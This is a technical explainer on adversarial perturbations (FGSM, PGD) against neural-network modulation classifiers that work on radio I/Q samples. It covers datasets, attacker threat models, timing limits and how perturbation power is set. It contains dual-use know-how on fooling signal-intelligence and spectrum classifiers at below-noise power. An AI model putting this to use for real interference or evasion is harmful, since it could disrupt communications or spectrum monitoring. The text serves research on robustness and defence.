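# Low-power adversarial perturbations against neural-network modulation classifiers: FGSM and PGD attacks on I/Q data

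## How neural networks classify modulation from I/Q samples

Automatic modulation classification identifies a transmitter's modulation scheme from the received radio signal alone. The leading method now is to feed the digitised signal directly into a neural network. As with neural networks for images, an attacker who can compute how the network responds to its input can add a weak interfering signal, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the network choose the wrong scheme. Random noise of the same power would cause far fewer errors. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) are two standard methods for computing such a perturbation. Both work on I/Q samples, the pairs of numbers in which a digital receiver stores a signal.

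### Modulation and the I/Q plane

A radio transmitter sends information by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier, which is a sine wave at the transmitter's chosen frequency. The modulation scheme is the rule that relates these variations to the information. In analogue schemes such as AM and FM, the carrier follows a continuous source, such as a voice. In digital schemes, the transmitter picks one of a fixed set of carrier states in each short interval, called a symbol period, and each state represents one group of bits.

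Two numbers per instant describe any such signal. The in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q are the weights of a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency $f_c$:

$$s(t) = I(t)\cos(2\pi f_c t) - Q(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t)$$

When I is plotted on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical, the distance of the point (I, Q) from the origin is the carrier's amplitude, and the point's angle from the I axis is the carrier's phase. A receiver recovers the two values by multiplying the incoming signal by a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, filtering out the high-frequency terms and digitising the results at regular intervals. The resulting I/Q samples represent the signal at baseband, which means with the carrier removed.

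The digital schemes make distinct patterns in this plane, called constellations. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two points on opposite sides of the origin and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK (quadrature phase-shift keying) has four points on a circle, 90 degrees apart, and carries two bits. QAM16 (quadrature amplitude modulation with 16 states) has a four-by-four grid of points and encodes four bits in both amplitude and phase. Noise blurs points together more easily in denser constellations because the points are closer. At the same average power of 1, neighbouring points are 2 apart in BPSK, 1.41 in QPSK and 0.63 in QAM16.

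The samples a classifier receives rarely form a clean constellation. Transmitters smooth the transitions between symbols to keep the signal within its band, so most samples fall between constellation points. The oscillators in the transmitter and receiver never run at exactly the same frequency, which makes the whole constellation rotate. Reflections from buildings and vehicles add overlapping, delayed copies of the signal, and noise scatters every sample.

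The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how bad the scattering is. It is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise, usually expressed in decibels as $10\log_{10}(P_\text{signal}/P_\text{noise})$. At 0 dB the two powers are equal. At 18 dB the signal power is about 63 times the noise power, and at −20 dB the noise power is 100 times the signal power.

### Who needs a modulation classifier

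A cooperating receiver, such as a phone on its own network, seldom has to infer the modulation scheme, because the communication standard fixes it or the transmitter specifies it in a header whose format the receiver already knows. Classification is needed when the receiver has no prior knowledge of the signal. *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks* (Tokluoglu and Keresteci, 2026) calls these cases non-cooperative scenarios.

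Regulators who monitor the spectrum have to identify the modulation of unknown signals when they look for the source of interference. Military and intelligence services that intercept other people's transmissions have to do the same, since they can't demodulate a signal properly without knowing its modulation. A civilian use is dynamic spectrum access, in which radios share frequencies by sensing who else is transmitting. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) had this use in mind in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, because a radio that can tell whether a nearby transmitter is a broadcast station, a radar or a data link can avoid interfering with it.

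### From likelihoods and features to raw samples

Before neural networks, engineers had two families of methods, which Ijaz and Aafaq (2026), in *HFEMCNet*, contrast with the newer approach. Likelihood-based methods treat each candidate scheme as a hypothesis and ask how probable the received values would be under it. In the simplest case, with one received value $r_n$ per symbol, a known channel gain $h$ and a known noise power $\sigma^2$, the likelihood of a scheme $m$ with constellation points $s_1, \dots, s_M$ is

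$$p(r_1,\dots,r_N \mid m) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{|r_n - h s_k|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A maximum-likelihood classifier computes how probable the received samples are under each modulation scheme and picks the scheme with the highest probability. No method is more accurate when its assumptions hold and all schemes are equally common. But it needs an accurate estimate of the channel, which a receiver listening to an unknown transmitter does not have, and it takes much more computation when timing, phase and echoes are also unknown.

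Feature-based methods reduce the signal to a few statistics chosen by an expert, typically higher-order moments, which are averages of powers of the complex samples $x = I + jQ$. For example, the average of $x^2$ separates BPSK from QPSK because both BPSK points square to the same value, while the squares of the QPSK points cancel out. The average of $x^4$ separates QPSK from 8PSK (eight phases) in the same way. This approach takes little computation, but the result depends on how good the chosen statistics are, and they discard most of the signal's detail. *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) used a careful version as a baseline, reducing the 2,048 numbers in a 1,024-sample recording to 28 statistics and classifying them with an ensemble of decision trees.

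A neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns matter, instead of using features chosen by an expert. Its input is a window, a fixed run of consecutive I/Q samples, arranged as a table with I values in the top row and Q values in the bottom row. On 11 relatively easy modulations at high SNR, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy's best network reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for the tree baseline. The network also needed roughly 5 dB less SNR for the same accuracy. In the 2016 paper, the best network outperformed the feature-based classifiers by 2.5 to 5 dB at low SNR, but the two approaches did about equally well above 5 dB SNR.

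### RML2016.10a and VT-CNN2

Most of the research, including work on attacks, uses one public dataset, RML2016.10a, which Timothy O'Shea and Nathan West generated with GNU Radio, an open-source signal-processing toolkit. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018), the dataset holds 220,000 windows of 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 real numbers. Each window is labeled with its modulation and its SNR, which ranges from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. There are 1,000 windows for each combination of the 11 modulations and 20 SNR levels. A classifier that guessed the modulation at random would be right about 9% of the time.

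Eight of the modulations are digital: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, PAM4 (four amplitude levels), and the two frequency-shifting schemes CPFSK and GFSK. The other three are analogue: WBFM (wideband FM, as in broadcast radio) and two forms of amplitude modulation, AM-DSB and AM-SSB.

The network that goes with the dataset is VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network from the 2016 paper, where it appears as CNN2. A convolutional layer slides short filters along its input and records how strongly each one responds at every position. VT-CNN2 has two such layers and two fully connected ones:

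1. The first layer applies 256 filters, each three samples long, to the I row and the Q row separately. They come to respond to edges and slopes in the waveform.
2. The second layer applies 80 filters that span both rows, so that it can pick up joint movements of I and Q, such as a change of phase.
3. A fully connected layer of 256 units combines these responses over the whole window.
4. The output layer has 11 units, one per modulation, and a softmax function turns their values into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's answer is the modulation with the highest probability.

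O'Shea and colleagues compared the learned filters to matched filters, the templates that a conventional receiver slides along a signal to find known symbols. Unlike a conventional receiver, the network learns its templates from training data.

### Faults in the dataset, and its successors

Some classifier errors on this kind of data occur because the signals themselves are ambiguous. In the 2016 paper, which used an earlier version of the dataset, two confusions remained even at 18 dB. The classifier sometimes mistook WBFM for AM-DSB, which the paper attributes to pauses in the recorded voice, when both schemes send a bare carrier. It also sometimes mistook 8PSK for QPSK, which the paper attributes to 8PSK signals that happen to use only the points shared with QPSK. The first explanation is convincing, but the second can account for little of the confusion, because with random bits and at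 least eight symbols in a window, fewer than 1% of 8PSK windows would use only those points.

The code that generated RML2016.10a has other faults, which a later dataset, RML22, corrects. The original code applied frequency and clock errors too small to matter and simulated a static line-of-sight channel instead of a fading one. It used the wrong source material for the analogue schemes and the wrong modulation index for GFSK. It also scaled the noise incorrectly, so the real SNR spans −40 to 40 dB instead of the intended −20 to 20 dB. This last error matters for attack studies because it carries over to any other power ratio derived from the SNR label.

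Simulated data can also contain clues that real signals lack. In *Synthetic Wireless Signal Generation for Neural Network Algorithms*, Burns, Martin and colleagues trained networks to classify four modulations and found they were over 95% accurate at −40 dB, where the noise has 10,000 times the power of the signal. The networks had learned to recognise distortions that GNU Radio's channel model left in the data. When the researchers replaced the channel model with plain noise, accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance level. They did not test RML2016.10a, but its data was also generated with GNU Radio.

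Several datasets have joined RML2016.10a since.

| Dataset | Windows | I/Q pairs per window | Modulations | SNR (dB) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a | 220,000 | 128 | 11 | −20 to 18 | Simulation |
| RML2016.10b | 1,200,000 | 128 | 10 | −20 to 18 | Simulation |
| RML2018.01a | 2,555,904 | 1,024 | 24 | −20 to 30 | Indoor laboratory |
| HisarMod2019.1 | 780,000 | 1,024 | 26 | −20 to 18 | Simulation |
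| RML22 | 1,260,000 in one 2025 version | 128 | 10 | −20 to 20 | Simulation |

RML2018.01a grew out of the 2017 study, which simulated channels and also sent signals across a room between two software-controlled radios. The dataset adds dense schemes such as QAM256 that are hard to tell apart. Larger datasets are not always harder to classify. The survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) rates the 26 modulations of HisarMod2019.1 as easier to identify because the simulated channels are milder, and it describes the simulated environment behind RML2016.10a as harsh. RML22 is provided as generating code, so users choose its size; *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025) generated 1.26 million windows and kept only those from −6 to 14 dB.

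DeepSig, the company that hosts the RadioML datasets, now offers them for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make their own from real data, but few have done so. *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) still used RML2016.10a as a test set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on the 10 dB portion of RML2018.01a in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*.

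### Accuracy without an attack

Newer networks have added parts to the convolutional design. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Modulation Classification* (2017) reports a gain of about 13.5% over the original network with recurrent layers, which read the samples in order and keep a memory of earlier ones. MCLDNN, a later design still used as a benchmark, passes the I row, the Q row and the two together through separate convolutional layers before two recurrent ones. Ijaz and Aafaq's HFEMCNet also takes the signal's frequency spectrum as input, and they report that it outperforms contemporary networks on RML2016.10a, RML2016.10b and RML2018.01a.

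Even at the highest signal-to-noise ratios, classifiers make errors on RML2016.10a. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) treats MCLDNN as the state of the art and reports a peak accuracy of 91% on that dataset and 97% on RML2018.01a. RML2018.01a has 24 modulations rather than 11, but its windows are eight times as long, its channels are milder, and its highest signal-to-noise ratio is higher.

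Accuracy falls sharply as noise increases. Tokluoglu and Keresteci's recurrent network, which classifies digital modulations only, is right 98.5% of the time at 15 dB and 55.3% at −10 dB. In the middle of the SNR range, accuracy also depends strongly on where the signals came from. At 0 dB, a convolutional network that Burns and colleagues tested on four modulations scored 100% on signals simulated in GNU Radio, 67% on signals simulated in MATLAB, and 83% on signals sent over the air between two radios about a metre apart. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its dataset. A single average over all SNRs also means little, because it mixes windows that any decent classifier gets right with windows that are close to pure noise.

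The 2016 paper reports an average accuracy of 87.4% across all SNRs for the original network, but this figure does not indicate VT-CNN2's accuracy on RML2016.10a because it was measured on an earlier set of about 160,000 windows. It is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of around 50% that the paper reports for its classifiers at −6 dB, since the average covers SNRs down to −20 dB. Neighbouring windows in the earlier set overlap by half, which would inflate the score if some neighbours were in the training data and others in the test data. Even studies that use the same dataset split it differently: Sadeghi and Larsson trained on 50% of the windows, *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* used 60%, and *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* used 80%.

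### Loss, input gradient and adversarial example

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Modulation classifiers generally use cross-entropy, which for a single window equals $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true modulation $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01. Training runs through the labelled windows many times. After each batch, backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight in the network, and the optimiser moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

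The same algorithm can answer a different question. With the weights held fixed, it can compute how the loss would change with every input value, and the result is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For a window of RML2016.10a this is a list of 256 numbers, one for each I value and each Q value. A large positive entry means that raising that value slightly would make the network noticeably more wrong. For a small perturbation $r$, Sadeghi and Larsson use the linear approximation

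$$L(\theta, x + r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + r^{\mathsf T}\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the weights. The last term explains why a weak perturbation can do so much. Suppose that all 256 entries of the gradient have the same magnitude $g$ and that the attacker shifts every input value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. If each shift has the sign of its gradient entry, the contributions add up to $256\,\varepsilon g$. If the signs are random, as with noise, most of them cancel and the total is typically around $16\,\varepsilon g$. The power is the same in both cases, but the first perturbation raises the loss about 16 times as much.

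An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. One definition takes the smallest change $r$ to the input $x$ that alters the answer, minimising $\|r\|_2$ subject to the network naming a different modulation for $x + r$ than for $x$. The norm $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it suits radio because its square is proportional to the perturbation's power. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, instead maximise the loss over all perturbations whose norm is at most a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. FGSM and PGD are approximate solutions to that second problem.

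Researchers in computer vision discovered adversarial examples by making changes to images that were too small for a person to notice. Sadeghi and Larsson applied the idea to modulation classification in 2018. They attacked VT-CNN2 using the RML2016.10a dataset, choosing both because anyone could download them. Since people don't look at I/Q samples, they judged whether a perturbation was small by comparing it with the receiver's noise. Perturbations weaker than that noise still considerably reduced the network's accuracy.

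## Deciding who the attacker is and what the attacker knows

Sadeghi and Larsson added their perturbations directly to the I/Q samples that entered VT-CNN2. An attacker who has only a radio must send the perturbation through the air, and it may arrive weakened, rotated in phase or late. A tester therefore needs a threat model before computing anything. The threat model specifies where the perturbation enters, which wrong answer the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows.

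### Three positions for the attacker

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) sorts attacks by where they start. In a direct-access attack, the attacker adds the perturbation inside the receiver, after the radio has digitised the signal. This requires control of the receiver's signal processing, which would also let the attacker overwrite the classifier's output. Direct access is therefore mainly useful for testing, because it shows how the classifier performs in the worst case.

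In a self-protection attack, the transmitter perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2021), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, study a transmitter that alters its own symbols while trying to keep the message readable for the intended receiver. This requirement constrains the perturbation, which also reaches the intended receiver and can cause bit errors there.

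In a separate-emitter attack, a device other than the signal's transmitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the receiver. Flowers and colleagues call this "cover" when the device shields a friendly transmitter. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone swarm in which most drones carry simple radios that cannot alter their own waveforms, so one better-equipped drone transmits perturbations for all of them. A hostile device can also transmit perturbations this way to attack a receiver that relies on its classifier in order to share spectrum.

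The difference is easy to see in the signal that reaches the classifier. Let $s$ be the transmitted signal, $r$ the perturbation and $n$ the receiver's noise. $H_t$ stands for everything the radio path from the transmitter does to a signal, and $H_a$ for what the path from a separate attacker does. In notation adapted from Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, the classifier receives

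$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct access:} &\quad H_t s + n + r\\
\text{self-protection:} &\quad H_t (s + r) + n\\
\text{separate emitter:} &\quad H_t s + H_a r(\tau) + n
\end{aligned}
$$

With direct access, $r$ arrives exactly as the attacker computed it. In self-protection, the path distorts the signal and the perturbation in the same way, so they stay aligned. A perturbation from a separate emitter takes its own path and arrives with a time lag $\tau$ relative to the part of the signal it was meant for.

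### What counts as success

The easiest goal is to lower the classifier's confidence without necessarily changing its answer. Flowers and colleagues measure this with the logits, the output layer's values before the softmax function. They take the logit $y_s$ of the true modulation and subtract the highest logit among the wrong ones:

$$\Delta_\text{logits} = y_s - \max_{i \neq s} y_i$$

A positive value means the classifier's answer was right, and a value near zero means the decision was close. Lower confidence helps an attacker if the receiver ignores uncertain answers.

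An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, which is enough for most operators who want to hide their transmissions. Sandler and colleagues describe reactive jammers, which listen for a particular modulation and interfere only once they detect it. A transmitter escapes such a jammer if the classifier labels the signal as any other modulation.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label. Bair and colleagues (2019) examined such attacks for radio signals. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) gives the example of a classifier for BPSK, QPSK, QAM16 and QAM64. An attacker who sends QAM16 and wants the classifier to label it QAM64 has a targeted goal, whereas an untargeted attacker would accept any wrong label. Impersonation needs a targeted attack. In dynamic spectrum access, for example, a radio that passes for a licensed user with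 priority can drive others off a channel.

Sandler and colleagues score targeted attacks separately for each pair of modulations:

$$A(s,t) = \frac{\text{windows of modulation } s \text{ that the classifier labels } t}{\text{all windows of modulation } s}$$

Targeted and untargeted success rates are not comparable. On RML2016.10a, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the ten wrong labels, but a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose.

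### Why the target modulation matters

Some wrong labels are much harder for an attacker to produce than others. BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, PAM4 and the QAM schemes belong to the linear family, in which each symbol is a point in the I/Q plane. The analogue schemes and the frequency-shifting schemes (CPFSK and GFSK) do not belong to this family.

Flowers and colleagues gradually strengthened an FGSM perturbation on individual windows. With the perturbation 10 dB below the signal, the classifier mislabeled a BPSK window as another linear scheme. At the highest perturbation power, it narrowly misclassified a QAM16 window as QAM64. Although the attack allowed any wrong label, both labels were in the same family as the correct one. The QAM16 window was also misclassified at a much lower perturbation power, starting about 30 dB below the signal, compared with about 15 dB for BPSK. Two windows are weak evidence,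 but constellation geometry also suggests that QAM16 is more vulnerable than BPSK.

At equal average power, moving every QAM16 point to the nearest QAM64 point takes a perturbation with about 4% of the signal's power. Moving the BPSK points to the nearest QPSK points takes about 59%. The attack needed only about 0.1% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the network makes mistakes long before one constellation has turned into another. GFSK keeps a constant amplitude, while a smoothed BPSK signal drops to zero whenever two successive symbols differ. To convert BPSK into GFSK, the perturbation would have to fill those gaps with about as much power as the signal itself.

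Flowers and colleagues infer from the BPSK window that the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on both the true modulation and the target. A tester who gets a classifier to label QAM16 as QAM64 has therefore not shown that the same attacker could get QAM16 labelled as FM.

The results of Sandler and colleagues follow the modulation families less neatly. They tried every source and target among the 24 modulations in their RadioML data. With PGD, BPSK was among the easier schemes to disguise, and 16PSK was among the easier targets. They also tried universal perturbations, which apply one fixed waveform to many signals. These mostly pushed the classifier towards AM-DSB-SC, and to a lesser extent towards 128QAM, whichever target the attacker had chosen. AM-DSB-SC is an analogue scheme, so many of these errors labelled digital signals as analogue. But it also varies along a single line in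 the I/Q plane, much as BPSK and PAM4 do, so closeness in that plane may affect a network's errors more than the textbook families do.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the input gradient, and computing it exactly requires the classifier's weights. An attack that uses the weights is a white-box attack. Flowers and colleagues also describe attackers who know the architecture and training data but not the weights, and attackers who can only submit a limited number of signals and observe the classifier's outputs.

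A white-box attack on a radio classifier depends on more than knowledge of the network. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, list three assumptions behind their white-box attacks: the attacker knows the exact input, acts in synchrony with the transmitter, and knows the classifier's architecture. They point out that the first two hold when the attacker is the transmitter. This is true for the signal as it leaves the antenna, but not for the classifier's input, which also contains the effects of the radio path and the eavesdropper's noise. The attacker also needs the network's weights, because two networks with the same architecture can have different gradients.

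| What the attacker needs | Direct access | Self-protection | Separate emitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weights | Not guaranteed, but easier to steal from inside the receiver | Must come from a leak or other intelligence | Must come from a leak or other intelligence |
| Training data | Not guaranteed; public in most experiments | Not guaranteed; public in most experiments | Not guaranteed; public in most experiments |
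| Exact signal | Known, including its noise | Known as sent, not as received | Overheard with different noise, and only after transmission |
| Channel | No path for the perturbation to cross | One path, shared by signal and perturbation | Separate paths to the attacker, from the attacker, and from transmitter to classifier |
| Timing | Exact | Aligned with the signal, but the start of the classifier's window is unknown | Must match both the signal and the window on arrival |

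The first two rows hardly depend on the attacker's position. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real classifier. However, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that the attack weakened even when the two networks differed only in the random seed used for training. The other three rows get worse from left to right.

Equipment also matters. Flowers and colleagues note that a separate emitter with a directional antenna could aim its energy at the eavesdropper and largely spare the friendly receiver. The eavesdropper's filters may remove parts of the perturbation outside the signal's band, and its analogue-to-digital converter may be too coarse to preserve fine detail.

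### The timing problem of a separate emitter

An attacker using a separate emitter has to receive the signal before tailoring a perturbation to it. A window of 128 samples at one million samples per second lasts 128 microseconds. The gradient at every position depends on the whole window, because the fully connected layers combine all of it. The attacker therefore can't compute even the first perturbation value until the last sample has arrived, and by then the window has passed.

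For a perturbation computed from $N$ samples at a rate of $f_s$, the lag is at least

$$\tau = \frac{N}{f_s} + t_c + \frac{d_{ta} + d_{ac} - d_{tc}}{c}$$

where $t_c$ is the computing time, $c$ is the speed of light, and the distances run from transmitter to attacker, attacker to classifier, and transmitter to classifier. The last term is the extra travel time of the detour through the attacker. At one million samples per second, a detour of 300 metres costs one sample. But even with instant computation and no detour, the perturbation is a full window late. Sampling faster doesn't help, since the lag shrinks in microseconds but still amounts to at least 128 samples.

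The transmitter in a self-protection attack avoids this problem. It has the signal before sending it, so it can buffer the signal, compute the perturbation and transmit both together. It only has to keep up with its own data rate, but even that is demanding for PGD, which needs a new gradient at every step. Sandler and colleagues used 50 steps and windows of 1,024 samples, which last about 102 microseconds at 10 million samples per second. A transmitter processing one window at a time would have about 2 microseconds for each gradient, and they judge such attacks impractical at these rates. Faster or parallel hardware could solve the timing problem for the transmitter, but a separate emitter would still not have the samples in advance.

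A separate emitter can still tailor its perturbation to the signal if the signal is predictable. Many transmissions begin with a fixed preamble or repeat a beacon, and a device protecting a friendly transmitter could receive the data in advance over another link. Knowing only the modulation is much less useful. At eight samples per symbol, an RML2016.10a window holds about 16 symbols, and 16 QPSK symbols can form more than four billion sequences. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues sketch a scenario for civilian networks in which an eavesdropper near the transmitter decodes the signal and sends perturbations "on the fly", relying on the modulation to stay the same for a while. It may well do so, but the scenario is weakened because the next window will contain different symbols.

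The attacker's remaining options are to use a perturbation that doesn't depend on the particular signal, or to send one late and hope it still works. Sandler and colleagues choose a universal perturbation, computed in advance, and argue that it needs no synchronisation. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler accept that a universal perturbation can be shifted by whole windows, but say that it can't be shifted freely by a fraction of a window. Their objection is sound in principle, because the part of a perturbation designed for a window's first sample may land on its fiftieth. For perturbations computed from the overheard signal, they treat the lag as a variable and report that a low-power attack can still reduce accuracy significantly when misaligned.

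### Which results are upper bounds

An attacker with direct access could add any perturbation that might arrive by radio, so the best possible direct-access attack at a given received power is at least as effective as any other attack at that power. A classifier that withstands it will also withstand any attack from outside the receiver at the same received power. However, a successful direct-access attack doesn't show that a radio attack would succeed.

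However, published figures come from particular attack methods, which may not find the most damaging perturbation. For example, Sandler and colleagues computed one universal perturbation for each modulation, and at low power it reduced accuracy more than PGD did. PGD chose a perturbation for each window separately and could have chosen the universal one, so its low-power result can't have been the worst case. A direct-access figure from one-step FGSM is an even less certain bound.

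With that reservation, the white-box results of Sadeghi and Larsson and the direct-access results of Flowers and colleagues are upper bounds on the success of both kinds of radio attacker. They overstate success most when the attack uses the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, since a little noise in transit can change it back. Flowers and colleagues also simulated self-protection with noise, frequency errors and timing errors, again with full knowledge of the weights, so those results are an upper bound for a transmitter that has only a surrogate model or whose signal also suffers echoes.

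*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding bound for separate emitters. It assumes a white-box attacker that knows the network, the receiver's input and the channel, and whose perturbation arrives in sync with the signal. An emitter that only reacts to an unpredictable signal cannot meet those conditions, however good its equipment. The paper later relaxes several of them. Universal perturbations give a more realistic estimate for a separate emitter.

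### What the attacker gains over noise

A conventional jammer can transmit random noise and needs to know little more than the frequency. An adversarial perturbation needs less power. In the direct-access test of Flowers and colleagues on RML2016.10a, FGSM pushed accuracy below random guessing with a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, for the same effect. When Sandler and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of a universal perturbation, it did little more harm than noise, so the damage had come from the arrangement of the values rather than their power.

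Lower power also makes the attack harder to detect. *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling* (2021) explains that a small perturbation looks like slight additional noise at the receiver. But low power doesn't guarantee that the attack will go undetected. In a noise-free BPSK example, Flowers and colleagues found the FGSM perturbation easy to identify in the Q values, where the signal was absent, because FGSM gives the perturbation a box shape.

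The attacker needs much of the knowledge in the table to get this advantage, and each gap in that knowledge reduces it. If poor timing and an inexact surrogate together reduce the advantage by more than 8 dB against the classifier that Flowers and colleagues tested, the attacker would do better to transmit noise.

The perturbation is also specific to the type of receiver it targets. Noise harms any receiver, but *Targeted adversarial examples against RF deep classifiers* (2019) found that a targeted attack worked against a neural network and not against a classical demodulator. A device that protects friendly radios can therefore mislead an eavesdropper without disrupting their communication. An attacker who wants to stop communication altogether gains little from the perturbation, unless the receiver uses a neural classifier to choose its demodulator.

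### Evidence of real use

None of these studies documents an attack on a modulation classifier in service. The closest are laboratory tests by Sandler and colleagues, who sent perturbed signals between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet apart (about 1.2 to 4.9 metres), including one test without a line of sight. A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks to avoid frequency errors, but an attacker and an eavesdropper would not have one. The researchers also report a demonstration in which the perturbation came from a separate source.

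The funding for this research shows military interest. A US Navy contract paid for the work of Sandler and colleagues, and the US Army Research Office supported Kim and colleagues and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler. This interest does not show that anyone has used the attacks, which also need a suitable target. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, described the technology mainly as a decision aid and listed research needed before it could replace existing techniques. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks, because the armed forces and intelligence services most likely to use them would have good reason to keep it secret.

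## Setting the perturbation's power and deciding what counts as imperceptible

Any classifier fails if the interference is strong enough, so an attack result means little unless the tester states the perturbation's power. Attack software usually takes a limit on how far each input value may move, rather than a power level. The tester has to convert between the two and then decide how much power still counts as imperceptible.

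### PSR, PNR and epsilon

Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two power ratios for attacks on modulation classifiers. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's average power $P_r$ divided by the signal's power $P_s$. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides $P_r$ by the noise power $P_n$ instead. Because

$$\frac{P_r}{P_n} = \frac{P_r}{P_s}\times\frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

the PNR equals the PSR multiplied by the SNR. Decibels are logarithmic, so the product becomes a sum:

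$$\text{PNR [dB]} = \text{PSR [dB]} + \text{SNR [dB]}$$

For example, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal is 10 dB below the noise when the SNR is 10 dB, but only 2 dB below it when the SNR is 18 dB.

Published studies fix different ratios. Kim and colleagues set the perturbation's power relative to the noise. Flowers and colleagues use $E_s/E_j$, the signal's energy per symbol divided by the perturbation's, and *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) uses the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR). Both are the PSR with the opposite sign in decibels, so an SPR of 20 dB is a PSR of −20 dB.

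The limit on each input value is called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). FGSM uses the whole allowance: it moves every I value and every Q value up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, except in the rare case of a zero gradient. Each I/Q pair therefore receives a perturbation of power

$$P_r = \varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 2\varepsilon^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{P_s \times 10^{\text{PSR}/10}}{2}}$$

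with the PSR in decibels.

If a signal has an average power of 1 and an SNR of 10 dB, the noise power is 0.1. A perturbation with a PNR of 0 dB has the same power as the noise, so $2\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$, $\varepsilon \approx 0.224$ and the PSR is −10 dB. At a PNR of −10 dB, the perturbation's power is 0.01, $\varepsilon \approx 0.071$ and the PSR is −20 dB.

Some attacks limit the norm $\|r\|_2$ instead. The norm over a window of 128 I/Q pairs is $\sqrt{128\,P_r}$. For FGSM this equals $16\varepsilon$, or about 3.6 at a PNR of 0 dB in this example. The same limit on a window of 1,024 pairs would allow an eighth of the average power.

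With PGD, the power is at most $2\varepsilon^2$. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, plotted the values of several kinds of perturbation under the same limit. Every FGSM value was at the limit, but many PGD values were smaller in magnitude. A comparison at equal $\varepsilon$ therefore gives FGSM more power than PGD, so testers should measure the power of the finished perturbation instead of inferring it from $\varepsilon$.

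### Epsilon depends on the input's scale

Flowers and colleagues give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.079 for a PSR of −10 dB, while the example above needs 0.224 for the same ratio. The difference comes from the scale of the signal. They set the average energy per symbol to 1, and with $\text{sps}$ samples per symbol that energy is

$$E_s = \frac{\text{sps}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i|^2 = 1$$

FGSM's sign pattern is $\pm1$ in I and $\pm1$ in Q, so it has magnitude $\sqrt2$ at every sample and an energy per symbol of $2\times\text{sps}$. Multiplying the pattern by $\varepsilon$ multiplies its energy by $\varepsilon^2$. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation must have a tenth of the signal's energy:

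$$\varepsilon^2 \times 2 \times \text{sps} = 0.1 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2\times 8}} \approx 0.079$$

One unit of energy spread over eight samples gives an average power of 1/8 per sample. The perturbation's power is a tenth of that, $2\varepsilon^2 = 0.0125$. The signal's amplitude and $\varepsilon$ are both smaller by a factor of $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8, than they would be at unit power per sample. The general formula in the paper has $E_s/E_j$ under the root where the inverse belongs. As printed, it gives $\varepsilon = 0.79$, which makes the perturbation 20 dB too strong.

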